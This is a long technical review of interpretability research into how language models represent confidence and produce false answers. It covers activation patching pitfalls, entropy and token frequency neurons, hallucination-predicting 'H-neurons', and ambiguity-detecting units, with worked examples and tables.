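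The locations that mattered formed two clusters, one at the tokens of the subject's name in the earlier layers and one at the last token of the question in the later layers. Attention heads carried information from the first cluster to the second, but often in different layers for the answer than for the confidence signal, so the locations that mattered for the answer and for the confidence signal overlapped largely but not completely.

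Teplica and colleagues also zeroed whole attention and feed-forward components, one at a time, on five sets of questions. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, the effect on the probe predicted the effect on accuracy better than chance, though the fit was modest, with a median R² of 0.33. Large models often work almost normally after losing one component, so the researchers also removed random subsets, with a 20% chance of removing each component. The results again suggested that the probe and accuracy depend on shared components.

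These results support the view that the confidence signal is a by-product of recall, but they are much weaker evidence about individual neurons. The smallest unit the researchers restored or removed was a whole vector, and a feed-forward layer that matters for both recall and confidence could contain different neurons for each. The probe is also an addition to the model, so a location that affects the probe's output does not necessarily affect the text the model generates.

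The tracing experiment also left out confident errors, the cases of most interest here. It included only questions for which the model gave the correct first token a probability above 5%, because below that there was too little recall to restore. When the researchers looked at some confident errors, the probe seemed to follow the path that led to the model's wrong answer.

### How these tests can mislead

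A neuron can matter even if removing it has little effect, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. If a neuron normally adds 1.0 to D, removing it would lower D by only 0.3 with that much compensation. A single neuron's effect is probably small already, so the measured remainder could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

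Testing two neurons together can reveal whether they are interchangeable. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching components one at a time generally can't establish whether one component's effect stays the same when another changes. Their alternative uses four runs, with neither component changed, each changed alone, and both changed, while holding the second component at its assigned value throughout. The interaction is

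T = D_both − D_first − D_second + D_neither

Suppose patching either of two neurons alone raises D by 0.7, but patching both raises it by only 0.8. Then T is 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.6, which suggests that either neuron can largely replace the other. If T is zero, their effects add up. Kadu and colleagues found nearly additive effects for pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, where the interaction was typically 2.6% of the second head's usual effect.

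Large interventions cause a different problem, since they can push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. For example, Ferrando and colleagues asked a small Gemma model for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it knew nothing about, and added, at increasing strength, a direction associated with unknown names. With no intervention, the model invented an answer, Berlin. At moderate strengths it declined to answer. At higher strengths it called him a soccer player, changed his name to Barnhart, and eventually produced a fragment of a word followed by an apology for lacking information. A program that searched for refusal phrases would count that last reply as a success.

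Early work on where models store facts had a similar problem. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to a subject's name, restored parts of the original activity, and found that the early-middle feed-forward layers mattered most. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise, they replaced the name with a realistic alternative, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The clear peak around layer 16 then largely disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names.

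Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. In a separate task about names, certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Adding noise made the heads split their attention almost evenly between two names. The original experiments had also restored several neighbouring layers at once, which gave a higher peak than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

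In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers causal tracing identified as important for a fact did not predict which layers were best to edit to change it. So even if a candidate hallucination neuron has a high patching score, adjusting it may not be a good way to reduce false answers.

A patch can even work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Kadu and colleagues mention this problem, which Makelov and colleagues had described for patches along a direction. Suppose neuron A is 0 for James and 2 for Brown, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Neuron B is 0 in both runs, but would cause a refusal if it became active. The value along a direction that weights the two neurons equally differs between the runs only because of A. Copying Brown's value along that direction into the James run raises both neurons to 1. The model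 then refuses because of B, which played no part in either original run.

Copying one neuron's activation avoids this problem because only that neuron changes, and its new value comes from a real run. The risk is greater for directions that researchers train to have a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares such directions with patches that copy a whole state. When the researchers held the model's attention fixed, the whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect. But part of the learned directions' effect did not follow the normal route, and that part depended largely on changes in attention.

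### A protocol for one candidate neuron

No single test covers everything a hallucination neuron would have to do, but a series of tests could come close. The following protocol combines controls from several of these studies, and its numbers are suggestions.

1. Choose the neuron, the token at which to read it and the measures of success using one set of questions, then keep all of these fixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used 200 held-out questions in each domain for its interventions, which is a reasonable minimum. Include subjects as different as sport, medicine and geography, and report the AUROC for each separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

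2. Within each subject, include well-known and obscure topics, with true and false answers about both. This shows whether the neuron detects more than familiarity.

3. Patch the neuron in both directions between matched questions, using only values from its normal range. Report the change in each logit as well as F. Then repeat some of the runs with a different batch size, because rounding errors alone can change the output slightly. In one of Kadu and colleagues' experiments, most of the interactions they measured for control heads were too small to stand clear of this noise.

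4. Do the same to 99 random neurons from the same layer, matched for average activation and for the size of their output weights. If the candidate were no different from them, it would have a 1% chance of producing the largest effect. Cavus and colleagues used random neurons from the same layers as a control, and *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) shows why this matters: in its tests on medical questions, random neurons changed the output nearly as much as the selected ones.

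5. Find the 20 neurons whose activations correlate most closely with the candidate's, and patch each of those as well. Random neurons are too easy a comparison, because most of them carry no information about the answer. If several correlated neurons have the same effect, the candidate is one member of a group. Ablating the candidate alone, the other 20 alone, and all 21 together would then show whether the group can do without it.

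6. Scale the neuron down and up while the model writes complete replies to at least 500 questions, and count true answers, false answers and refusals separately. Otherwise a neuron that made the model refuse everything would appear to cure hallucination. Compare replies to the same question with and without the change. For example, if turning the neuron down corrects 30 false answers and spoils 10 true ones, the net gain is 20 answers, or 4 percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 experiments.

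7. Check the model's general ability after every intervention, including how well it predicts ordinary text and performs tasks that don't depend on recalling facts. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) includes a basic check of this kind. The share of replies in the required format stayed at 100% when the researchers suppressed the selected neurons, and was 99% when they amplified them and 97% when they suppressed random ones. A valid format is a low bar, though, since a badly damaged model might still meet it. If turning a neuron up produces more false answers but also worse arithmetic and grammar, there is little reason to connect it with hallucination in particular.

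## Are there neurons that set how confident the output is?

Entropy neurons are the best-understood neurons with any link to uncertainty. They change how spread out the output probabilities are but hardly affect which token ranks first. Researchers noticed them because of their unusual weights, rather than by looking for signs of error.

### How researchers found them

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) presents a tool for mapping the activity inside OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. Katz and Belinkov ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but the weights favoured no particular tokens. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that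 they might add something like a constant to the residual stream. They did not change the neurons to test their effect or connect them with the model's confidence, and a constant could not carry information about a particular answer.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found similar neurons in a different way. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so they expected neurons with very large weights to do something important. In one model the same size as GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th largest weights was in the final layer, where it could affect only the output. Yet its direct effect on the tokens' scores varied less from token to token than that of any of the model's other 98,303 neurons.

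Gurnee and colleagues held this neuron at a series of values and compared it with 20 random neurons. Higher values greatly increased the entropy of the output, but the rank of the correct next token stayed mostly the same. They also found a neuron in the layer before whose output weights pointed in nearly the opposite direction, and raising that one reduced the entropy. They named the first neuron an entropy neuron, but cautioned that forcing a neuron to a value doesn't show that the model uses it that way in normal operation, and that in some cases raising the neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

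### How a neuron can change confidence but not the answer

The explanation lies in the last two steps of the model's computation. A step called layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, first rescales the residual stream vector x. The output matrix W_U then turns the result into one score per token:

scores = W_U · (x − mean(x)) / std(x)

Here std(x) is the standard deviation of the numbers in the vector x. It is proportional to the vector's length after subtracting the mean.

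GPT-2 Small's output matrix computes 50,257 scores from the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, but Stolfo and colleagues found that it barely uses about a dozen of those dimensions. The six entropy neurons they studied write almost entirely into these little-used dimensions. This has little direct effect on the scores, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

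Suppose a model is asked how many Stanley Cups Dominik Hasek won. The right answer is two. Only three tokens could begin the reply: "Four", with a score of 4, "Two", with a score of 2, and "I", as in "I don't know", with a score of 0. Suppose also that the vector has a length of 10, none of it in the ignored directions. An entropy neuron then adds 17.3 in an ignored direction, at right angles to the rest of the vector. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20, so the normalisation divides by twice as much as before and the scores halve.

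| First token of the reply | Original score | Probability | Halved score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four" | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| "Two" | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| "I" | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Dividing every score by the same positive number can't change the order of the tokens. It has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that developers use to make a model's output more varied. A program that always picks the top token would still answer "Four". One that samples would give the correct answer about twice as often but would still be wrong most of the time.

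To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues measured how much each neuron affects the model's loss, which for a single token is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They fixed a neuron at its average activation and recorded the average size of the change in loss, which they call the total effect (TE). Then they did the same again but kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value. Any change that remained was the neuron's direct effect (DE) on the scores. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is then

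1 − DE / TE

For example, if holding a neuron at a fixed value changes the loss by 0.05 on average, but by only 0.01 when the divisor is also held fixed, then 80% of the neuron's effect on the loss goes through the divisor.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 random neurons did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed greatly, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the mechanism is common but varies in strength. One reason may be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Of two versions of a small Pythia model, the one trained with dropout had more pronounced ignored directions.

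If the explanation is right, entropy neurons should stop working in a model that has no normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes such models, made by replacing GPT-2's normalisation steps with fixed scaling one at a time and fine-tuning the model along the way. The entropy neurons no longer had any effect in these models.

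The altered models also predicted text nearly as well as the originals. Their loss on a filtered set of general text was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher, so GPT-2 can do without its entropy neurons, at least after some retraining. On the unfiltered text, however, the largest model's average loss jumped from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident about a very small number of passages. This may have little to do with entropy neurons, since the filter had removed passages with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning text.

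### What sets them off

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the final layer). Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, resetting it to the average whenever it rose above that. They found that the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar pattern of effects.

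The Hasek example shows how this can lower the average loss. If the text continued with "Four", halving the scores would raise the loss from 0.14 to 0.41. If it continued with "Two", the loss would fall from 2.14 to 1.41, and with "I" it would fall from 4.14 to 2.41. Even if "Two" were the only alternative, halving the scores would lower the average loss whenever "Four" was wrong more than about 26% of the time. The original probabilities imply that "Four" is wrong only 13% of the time, so the neuron helps if the model is overconfident.

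Neuron 11.2378 seems to respond to situations in which the model tends to be overconfident, so it can look like a hallucination neuron, becoming active when the model is confidently wrong. The best-studied of these situations is repeated text. When a passage appears a second time, a model can predict most of it by copying, and its confidence rises sharply.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text and, during the second copy, clipped the neuron's activation to its average from the first. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. In natural text that repeated a six-token phrase, clipping reduced entropy by up to 20%.

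They also traced part of what activates the neuron. Attention components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Disabling the most important induction head reduced the neuron's average activation during the repeated passage from about 9 to about 4. But when the researchers replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, which contains almost no information about the particular tokens, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron seems to respond mainly to the text repeating, whether or not the next token is in doubt.

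Another of the six neurons, 11.2870, is most active on the first few tokens of a repeat, when copying is riskiest. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may well introduce someone else.

### Token frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict tokens by how common they are overall. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M does roughly this. Its output is closer to the overall token frequencies when its entropy is higher. They chose this model because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens.

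They then found final-layer neurons that shift the output towards or away from those frequencies. These token frequency neurons change each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If one token is 100 times as common as another, their log frequencies differ by ln 100, or about 4.6. A neuron that adds −0.1 times the log frequency to each score would lower the common token's score by 0.46 relative to the rare one's, which reduces the odds of the common token over the rare one by 37%. Unlike shrinking all the scores by the same factor, this can change which token ranks first.

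Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M is one of them. When its activation rises, the output moves closer to the overall token frequencies and its entropy increases, which raises the loss when the model is right. Oddly, the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. According to the researchers, the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

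In repeated text, the same neuron had the opposite effect. Its activation rose during the second copy, and when the researchers removed that rise, the output became less confident. High activation of neuron 23.417 can therefore accompany either a loss or a gain of confidence, depending on the text.

### Why these neurons are not a hallucination alarm

No single entropy neuron shows how confident the model is. Six of them affect the output in GPT-2 Small, and not all in the same direction. On repeated text, clipping neuron 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, while clipping 11.2378 lowered it a great deal. The token frequency neurons also contribute, and Stolfo and colleagues expect that other components they didn't study do too. You can measure how spread out the probabilities are by calculating the entropy of the output, which includes the effects of all these components.

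Even the total measures doubt about the next token, which is often doubt about wording. If a reply about Hasek is equally likely to begin with "He", "Hasek" or "Dominik", the entropy at that point is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, well above the 0.44 nats at the wrong answer "Four" in the example. A detector that looked for high entropy would flag the harmless choice of an opening word and miss the mistake.

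A model's confidence in the next token carries some information about truth. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary training on text should make base models calibrated about the meaning of their answers as well as the exact tokens, provided the model can predict from the question how its answers would be distributed. The theory does not guarantee this for models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, or for models that reason step by step before answering.

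Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, about 50 of them are wrong, and the model is as confident in those as in the correct ones.

Some of the information may also be about familiarity. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on biographies of invented people made predictions with lower entropy about people from the training set than about new people. According to the paper, entropy could therefore reveal hallucinations "to some extent". That would help detect hallucinations about Orson Kovats but not about Hasek.

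The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found are common enough to matter. They appeared with several measures of certainty and a range of cut-offs, so the result doesn't depend on one poorly chosen cut-off. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a similar share of such errors and adds that many correct answers fell below the best cut-off for certainty.

One experiment has tested entropy neurons on factual statements, though not on a model's own mistakes. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave five models prompts that begin with a falsehood, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can repeat the falsehood, give the answer it learned in training, or say something else. They fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations and counted how often the model's answer changed from one of these types to another. In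 one case, the prompt claimed that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. The small model Phi-1.5 originally answered "English", but answered "Japanese" when its entropy neurons were fixed.

Such changes were rare, affecting between 0.1% and 1.0% of prompts. That was still more than for at least 98% of random sets of neurons in three of the models, and for just over 90% in the other two. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. Their evidence that the neurons protect learned facts is weaker:

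- In Mistral 7B, fixing the entropy neurons turned 2.2% of answers learned in training into copies of the false statement, compared with 0.6% for random neurons. Phi-1.5 also had a small excess, of 0.4% against 0.2%.
- In Llama 3 8B the figure was 0.5%, which is lower than the 0.9% for random neurons. GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B had no such changes at all.
- The clearest effect in Llama 3 8B was on prompts where the model had given neither answer. Of these, 6.2% changed to copying, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

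A more direct test would record each entropy neuron's activation at the answer token for true and false answers about equally well-known subjects, then check whether it separates them with a higher AUROC than the output's entropy does. It might, because a neuron that reduces misplaced confidence could be active even when the output's entropy is still low. Stolfo and colleagues studied only next-token prediction and left question answering to future research. Gao and colleagues found their H-neurons by searching directly for neurons that predict false answers.

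### The case for calling them dedicated

Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy neurons as dedicated circuitry for calibrating confidence, and there is a good case for this. In GPT-2 Small, only six of the 3,072 neurons in the final layer are of this kind. Their large weights incur a penalty during training, and the ignored directions take up space that the model could have used to distinguish tokens, so training would probably have removed both if they had no use. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in five model families. Intervening on the neurons also changes the output as the mechanism predicts, which is evidence of a causal effect that a probe alone can't provide.

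In at least some models, control over the spread of the output is concentrated in a few identifiable neurons, which counts against the idea that anything related to uncertainty must be distributed across the whole network. But these neurons control something narrower than Karpathy had in mind. In the Hasek example, the entropy neuron raises the probability of "I", the start of "I don't know", from 2% to 9%, but it can never make "I" more likely than "Four". Something else in the model has to change the order of the scores for that to happen.

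### Newer and fine-tuned models

Researchers don't fully agree on which neurons count as entropy neurons in newer models. The original description included large weights, but Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the neurons that write into the ignored directions have smaller weights than the others. They therefore dropped the requirement. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, kept it when they studied the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. From the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest weights, they selected the ten with the most even effect on the token scores. The two methods may well pick out different neurons, and the second always selects ten, whether or not all ten behave like entropy neurons.

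Du and colleagues wanted to know whether entropy neurons explain why fine-tuning changes a model's confidence. Such changes are well documented but vary in direction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning improved accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased the calibration error by 13.1%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

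On a different task, sorting users' requests by intent, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs and improved it in the other three, roughly halving the calibration error in two of them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's output can collapse during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that a more severe collapse is associated with worse calibration.

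Fine-tuning hardly changed the entropy neurons in the five pairs of base and fine-tuned models that Du and colleagues compared, which came from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. In each pair, at least eight of the ten selected neurons were the same, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons can't account for the differences in confidence.

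The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only the neurons' output weights, not their activations. Fine-tuning also alters the earlier layers, which determine when a neuron fires. An entropy neuron whose output weights stayed the same could be active in different situations after fine-tuning, or much less active overall, and so affect confidence differently. Running both versions of a model on the same questions and comparing the neurons' activations would show whether this happens.

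The confidence a model states in words is separate from the spread of its next-token probabilities, but fine-tuning seems to leave some of the mechanism behind stated confidence intact too. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions related to stated confidence from base models in three families. Adding these directions to the activations of the fine-tuned versions still raised or lowered the confidence those models stated. The paper suggests that fine-tuned models may be overconfident because they still have this signal but fail to express it faithfully.

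## Which neurons predict a false answer?

Gao and colleagues made the most direct search for hallucination neurons. They trained a sparse probe on all of a model's feed-forward neurons to find those that contribute more when the model is writing a false answer. In each of the six models they tested, a tiny fraction of the neurons (about 9 to 240) was enough to tell false trivia answers from true ones with 70% to 84% accuracy. This is the best evidence so far for dedicated hallucination neurons, but the probe found a group of them in each model, not a single one.

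### Collecting true and false answers

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They had each model answer each question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. They kept a question only if the model got it right all ten times, or wrong all ten times without ever saying it didn't know. They collected 1,000 of each kind.

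The filter is meant to remove lucky guesses and occasional slips. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time has a 3% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, and even at 90% the chance is 35%. The "always right" questions are therefore mostly ones the model reliably gets right. The "always wrong" questions can include both guesses and consistent mistakes, because ten different wrong answers qualify as well as the same one repeated ten times.

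GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital is Hartford". Orgad and colleagues had found that the signal peaks at these tokens. But a neuron's activation at a token reflects that token, so the model has already chosen the first token of its answer when the first measurement is taken. These neurons may detect a mistake while the model is writing it, but the search doesn't test whether they predict it beforehand.

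### Measuring a neuron's contribution

A neuron can have a high activation and still do very little, because its output weights may be small. Gao and colleagues therefore used a measure called CETT, which compares the size of one neuron's output with the size of its whole layer's output:

CETT_j = ‖n_j · w_out,j‖ / ‖h‖

Here n_j is the activation of neuron j, w_out,j is its vector of output weights, h is the combined output of all the neurons in the layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and an output weight vector of length 2, its output has length 1. If the layer's output has length 20, the neuron's CETT is 1/20, or 0.05.

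CETT divides the length of a neuron's output by the length of the layer's output. This is not quite the neuron's share of the output, because the outputs of different neurons point in different directions, so their CETT values need not add up to 1. For example, two outputs of length 3 and 4 at right angles add up to a vector of length 5, which gives the neurons CETT values of 0.6 and 0.8. CETT also ignores the sign of the activation, which can be negative in these models. And a neuron's CETT can rise without any change in its activation if the rest of the layer contributes less. A high CETT before or during false answers is therefore slightly different from a high activation.

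### Selecting the neurons

Each response provides two training examples for the probe, one with each neuron's average CETT over the answer tokens and one with its average over the remaining tokens. Examples from the answer tokens of false responses are labeled 1, and all others are labeled 0. The zeros from the answer tokens of true responses make the probe less likely to select neurons that respond to any factual claim, and the zeros from the remaining tokens make it less likely to select neurons that are active throughout the response.

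The formula printed in the paper contradicts this description. It labels the answer tokens of true responses 1 and those of false responses 0, which would train a detector of true answers. A sentence introducing the method has the same reversal. But the paper explains the reasons for the labels described above and defines the probe's output as the probability of a hallucination, so the formula is almost certainly a misprint. Anyone who followed the formula alone would select the wrong neurons.

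The probe is a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, with a weight θ_j for each neuron's CETT value x_j:

p = σ(θ · x)

Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

where y_i is the label of example i and p_i is the probability that the probe gives it. The first sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges λ for each unit of weight, whether positive or negative. A neuron keeps a weight of zero unless using it would improve the fit by more than the penalty costs, and most neurons fail that test.

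Some such penalty is essential, because Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and 2,000 responses provide only 4,000 training examples.

The paper defines H-neurons inconsistently. In one place they are all the neurons with non-zero weights, and in others only those with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is false. The definition affects what the detection scores mean. CETT is never negative, so a probe with only positive weights and no constant term would give every answer at least a 0.5 probability of being false and classify them all as false. The printed formula has no constant term, so either the probe has one that the formula omits, as descriptions of logistic regression sometimes do, or the probe also depends on neurons with negative weights, which contribute more when the answer is true.

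The number of neurons selected depends on λ. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one with the highest sum of two scores: the probe's accuracy on held-out data, and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the second score to avoid choosing neurons that the model needs for other purposes. Suppose one value of λ gives 82% detection accuracy and 55% on TriviaQA, while another gives 80% and 60%. They would choose the second, because its sum is 140 rather than 137, even though its neurons are worse at detecting false answers.

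This is a sensible way to find neurons that are safe to adjust, but if suppressing H-neurons does little harm to a model's trivia performance, that is partly because the researchers selected them for it. The size of the group is a compromise between two goals, so it doesn't measure how many neurons carry the signal. The procedure also doesn't show that these are the only neurons that could predict a false answer. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search, they confirmed the detection result but not that the neurons were unique.

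### How well the neurons predict false answers

For the tests, each model answered each question once, and Gao and colleagues kept equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The probe used only the answer tokens. The researchers trained it only on questions from TriviaQA, but also tested it on NQ-Open, another collection of general questions; BioASQ, which covers biomedicine; and questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

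For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy with H-neurons, then with random ones. The paper gives the size of each group as a share of the model's neurons, so the counts here are that share multiplied by the total.

| Model | Neurons used | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
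| Mistral 7B | about 160 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | about 13 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 35 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 240 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 9 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
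| Llama 3.3 70B | about 23 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The share of neurons that predict a false answer is 0.02 per thousand in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.35 per thousand in Mistral 7B. Their counts are so different because of this gap, since both models have the same total number of neurons. The smallest shares are heavily rounded, so the true count for Llama 3.3 70B could be anywhere from 11 to 34.

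The H-neurons predicted false answers better than the random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The advantage was 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and 8 to 15 points on NQ-Open. It was still 7 to 17 points on BioASQ, even though the probe had not been trained on a set of medical questions. A probe that relied only on quirks of TriviaQA would not have transferred this well. These results partly meet the requirement that a hallucination neuron should work across subjects, at least for the H-neurons as a group.

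The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where the H-neurons scored 43.1% and the random neurons 50.6%. With equal numbers of true and false replies, a score of 43.1% means that the probe flagged honest replies more often than fabricated ones, by about 14 percentage points. This result contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that the advantage of H-neurons is consistent "across all models and evaluation settings". The failure is important because the case in Karpathy's lecture is also an invented name. The probe has only about nine neurons, so a few that react unusually to strange names may be enough to spoil the result.

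Even the good scores overstate how useful the probe would be as an alarm, because the test sets contain equal numbers of true and false answers. If only 10% of Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers were false, and its probe were equally accurate on true and false ones, about 36% of the answers it flagged would actually be false.

Randomly chosen neurons also help predict false answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, about 23 neurons chosen at random from nearly 2.3 million reached 68.4% on TriviaQA. The H-neurons added 14 points, so a good part of what the probe detects is present in neurons almost anywhere in the model. One possible reason is that CETT uses the same denominator for all the neurons in a layer. If the layer's total output tends to be smaller for false answers, every neuron's CETT will carry some of that information.

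The table also doesn't compare H-neurons with the model's own probability for its answer, with a probe on a whole layer's output, or with a classifier that reads only the question and answer. Researchers have made these harder comparisons for other probes.

### False, unfamiliar or just an answer?

The 1,000 questions that a model always gets right are probably easier than the 1,000 it always gets wrong, and about better-known subjects. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar subjects could therefore get a positive weight without detecting falsehood. Cheang and colleagues found that they could identify many of a model's errors even from a subject's Wikipedia page views, and the training data for H-neurons does not rule out a similar shortcut.

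The results on invented things, such as made-up medicines, fit this explanation fairly well, because these things are unfamiliar to every model. In four of the six models, the probe scored higher on questions about them than on any of the real questions. In Gemma 3 27B, it scored 95.9% on invented things and 68.6% on NQ-Open.

Those high scores might also come from neurons that track whether the model answers at all. No direct answer to a question about a made-up medicine can be true, so the honest replies in that test presumably decline to answer or say that the medicine doesn't exist. A neuron that was active whenever the model answered, and quiet when it declined, would score very well. Gao and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. They scaled the H-neurons up and down, and argue from the results that these neurons promote over-compliance.

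That can't be the whole explanation, because the training set excluded refusals. The model answered the TriviaQA questions in both groups, and the probe still separated the true answers from the false ones. A neuron that only distinguished answering from declining couldn't have helped it do that. Unfamiliarity is harder to exclude. A good test would compare the H-neurons on a model's true and false answers to the same question, much as Orgad and colleagues did with their probe.

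### A single unit for ambiguous questions

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single neuron can carry a signal about whether a question is ambiguous, rather than whether an answer is false. The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of questions in which one version lacks a necessary detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" is paired with "Who was the president in 1989?", which has many correct answers because it doesn't specify a country.

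For each question, the researchers averaged the residual stream vector at layer 14 over all the tokens. They trained a probe on these averages for 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, then added random noise to the entries with the largest weights to see which ones the probe depended on most. It depended most on one entry in Mistral and Gemma and on three in Llama. The same entries mattered most in both question sets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA. On 2,000 test questions from each set, new probes that used only these entries were almost as accurate as probes that used the whole vector.

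| Model | Entries used | AmbigQA: selected / all | SituatedQA: selected / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90.3% / 93.3% | 92.4% / 94.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92.0% / 95.3% | 96.9% / 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 88.6% / 90.7% | 94.0% / 95.4% |

Other methods, such as asking the model whether the question was ambiguous, scored between 47% and 62%.

Zhang and colleagues call these entries neurons, but each is a single coordinate of the residual stream, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Every layer can add to each coordinate, so a strong signal in one may be the combined output of many neurons.

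Shifting these entries also changed how the models responded. The researchers took 500 ambiguous questions from each set, all of which the model had answered directly, and shifted the selected entries in the direction associated with refusing or asking for clarification. Shifting one entry stopped Mistral from giving a direct answer to 18% of the AmbigQA questions and Gemma to 13%. Shifting three entries stopped Llama from doing so for 52%. Shifting the whole vector stopped direct answers to between 54% and 69% of the same questions. Shifting the entries the other way made the models answer some questions they had previously declined. The researchers did not test randomly chosen entries, so it is unclear how much of the effect would come from disturbing any part of the vector.

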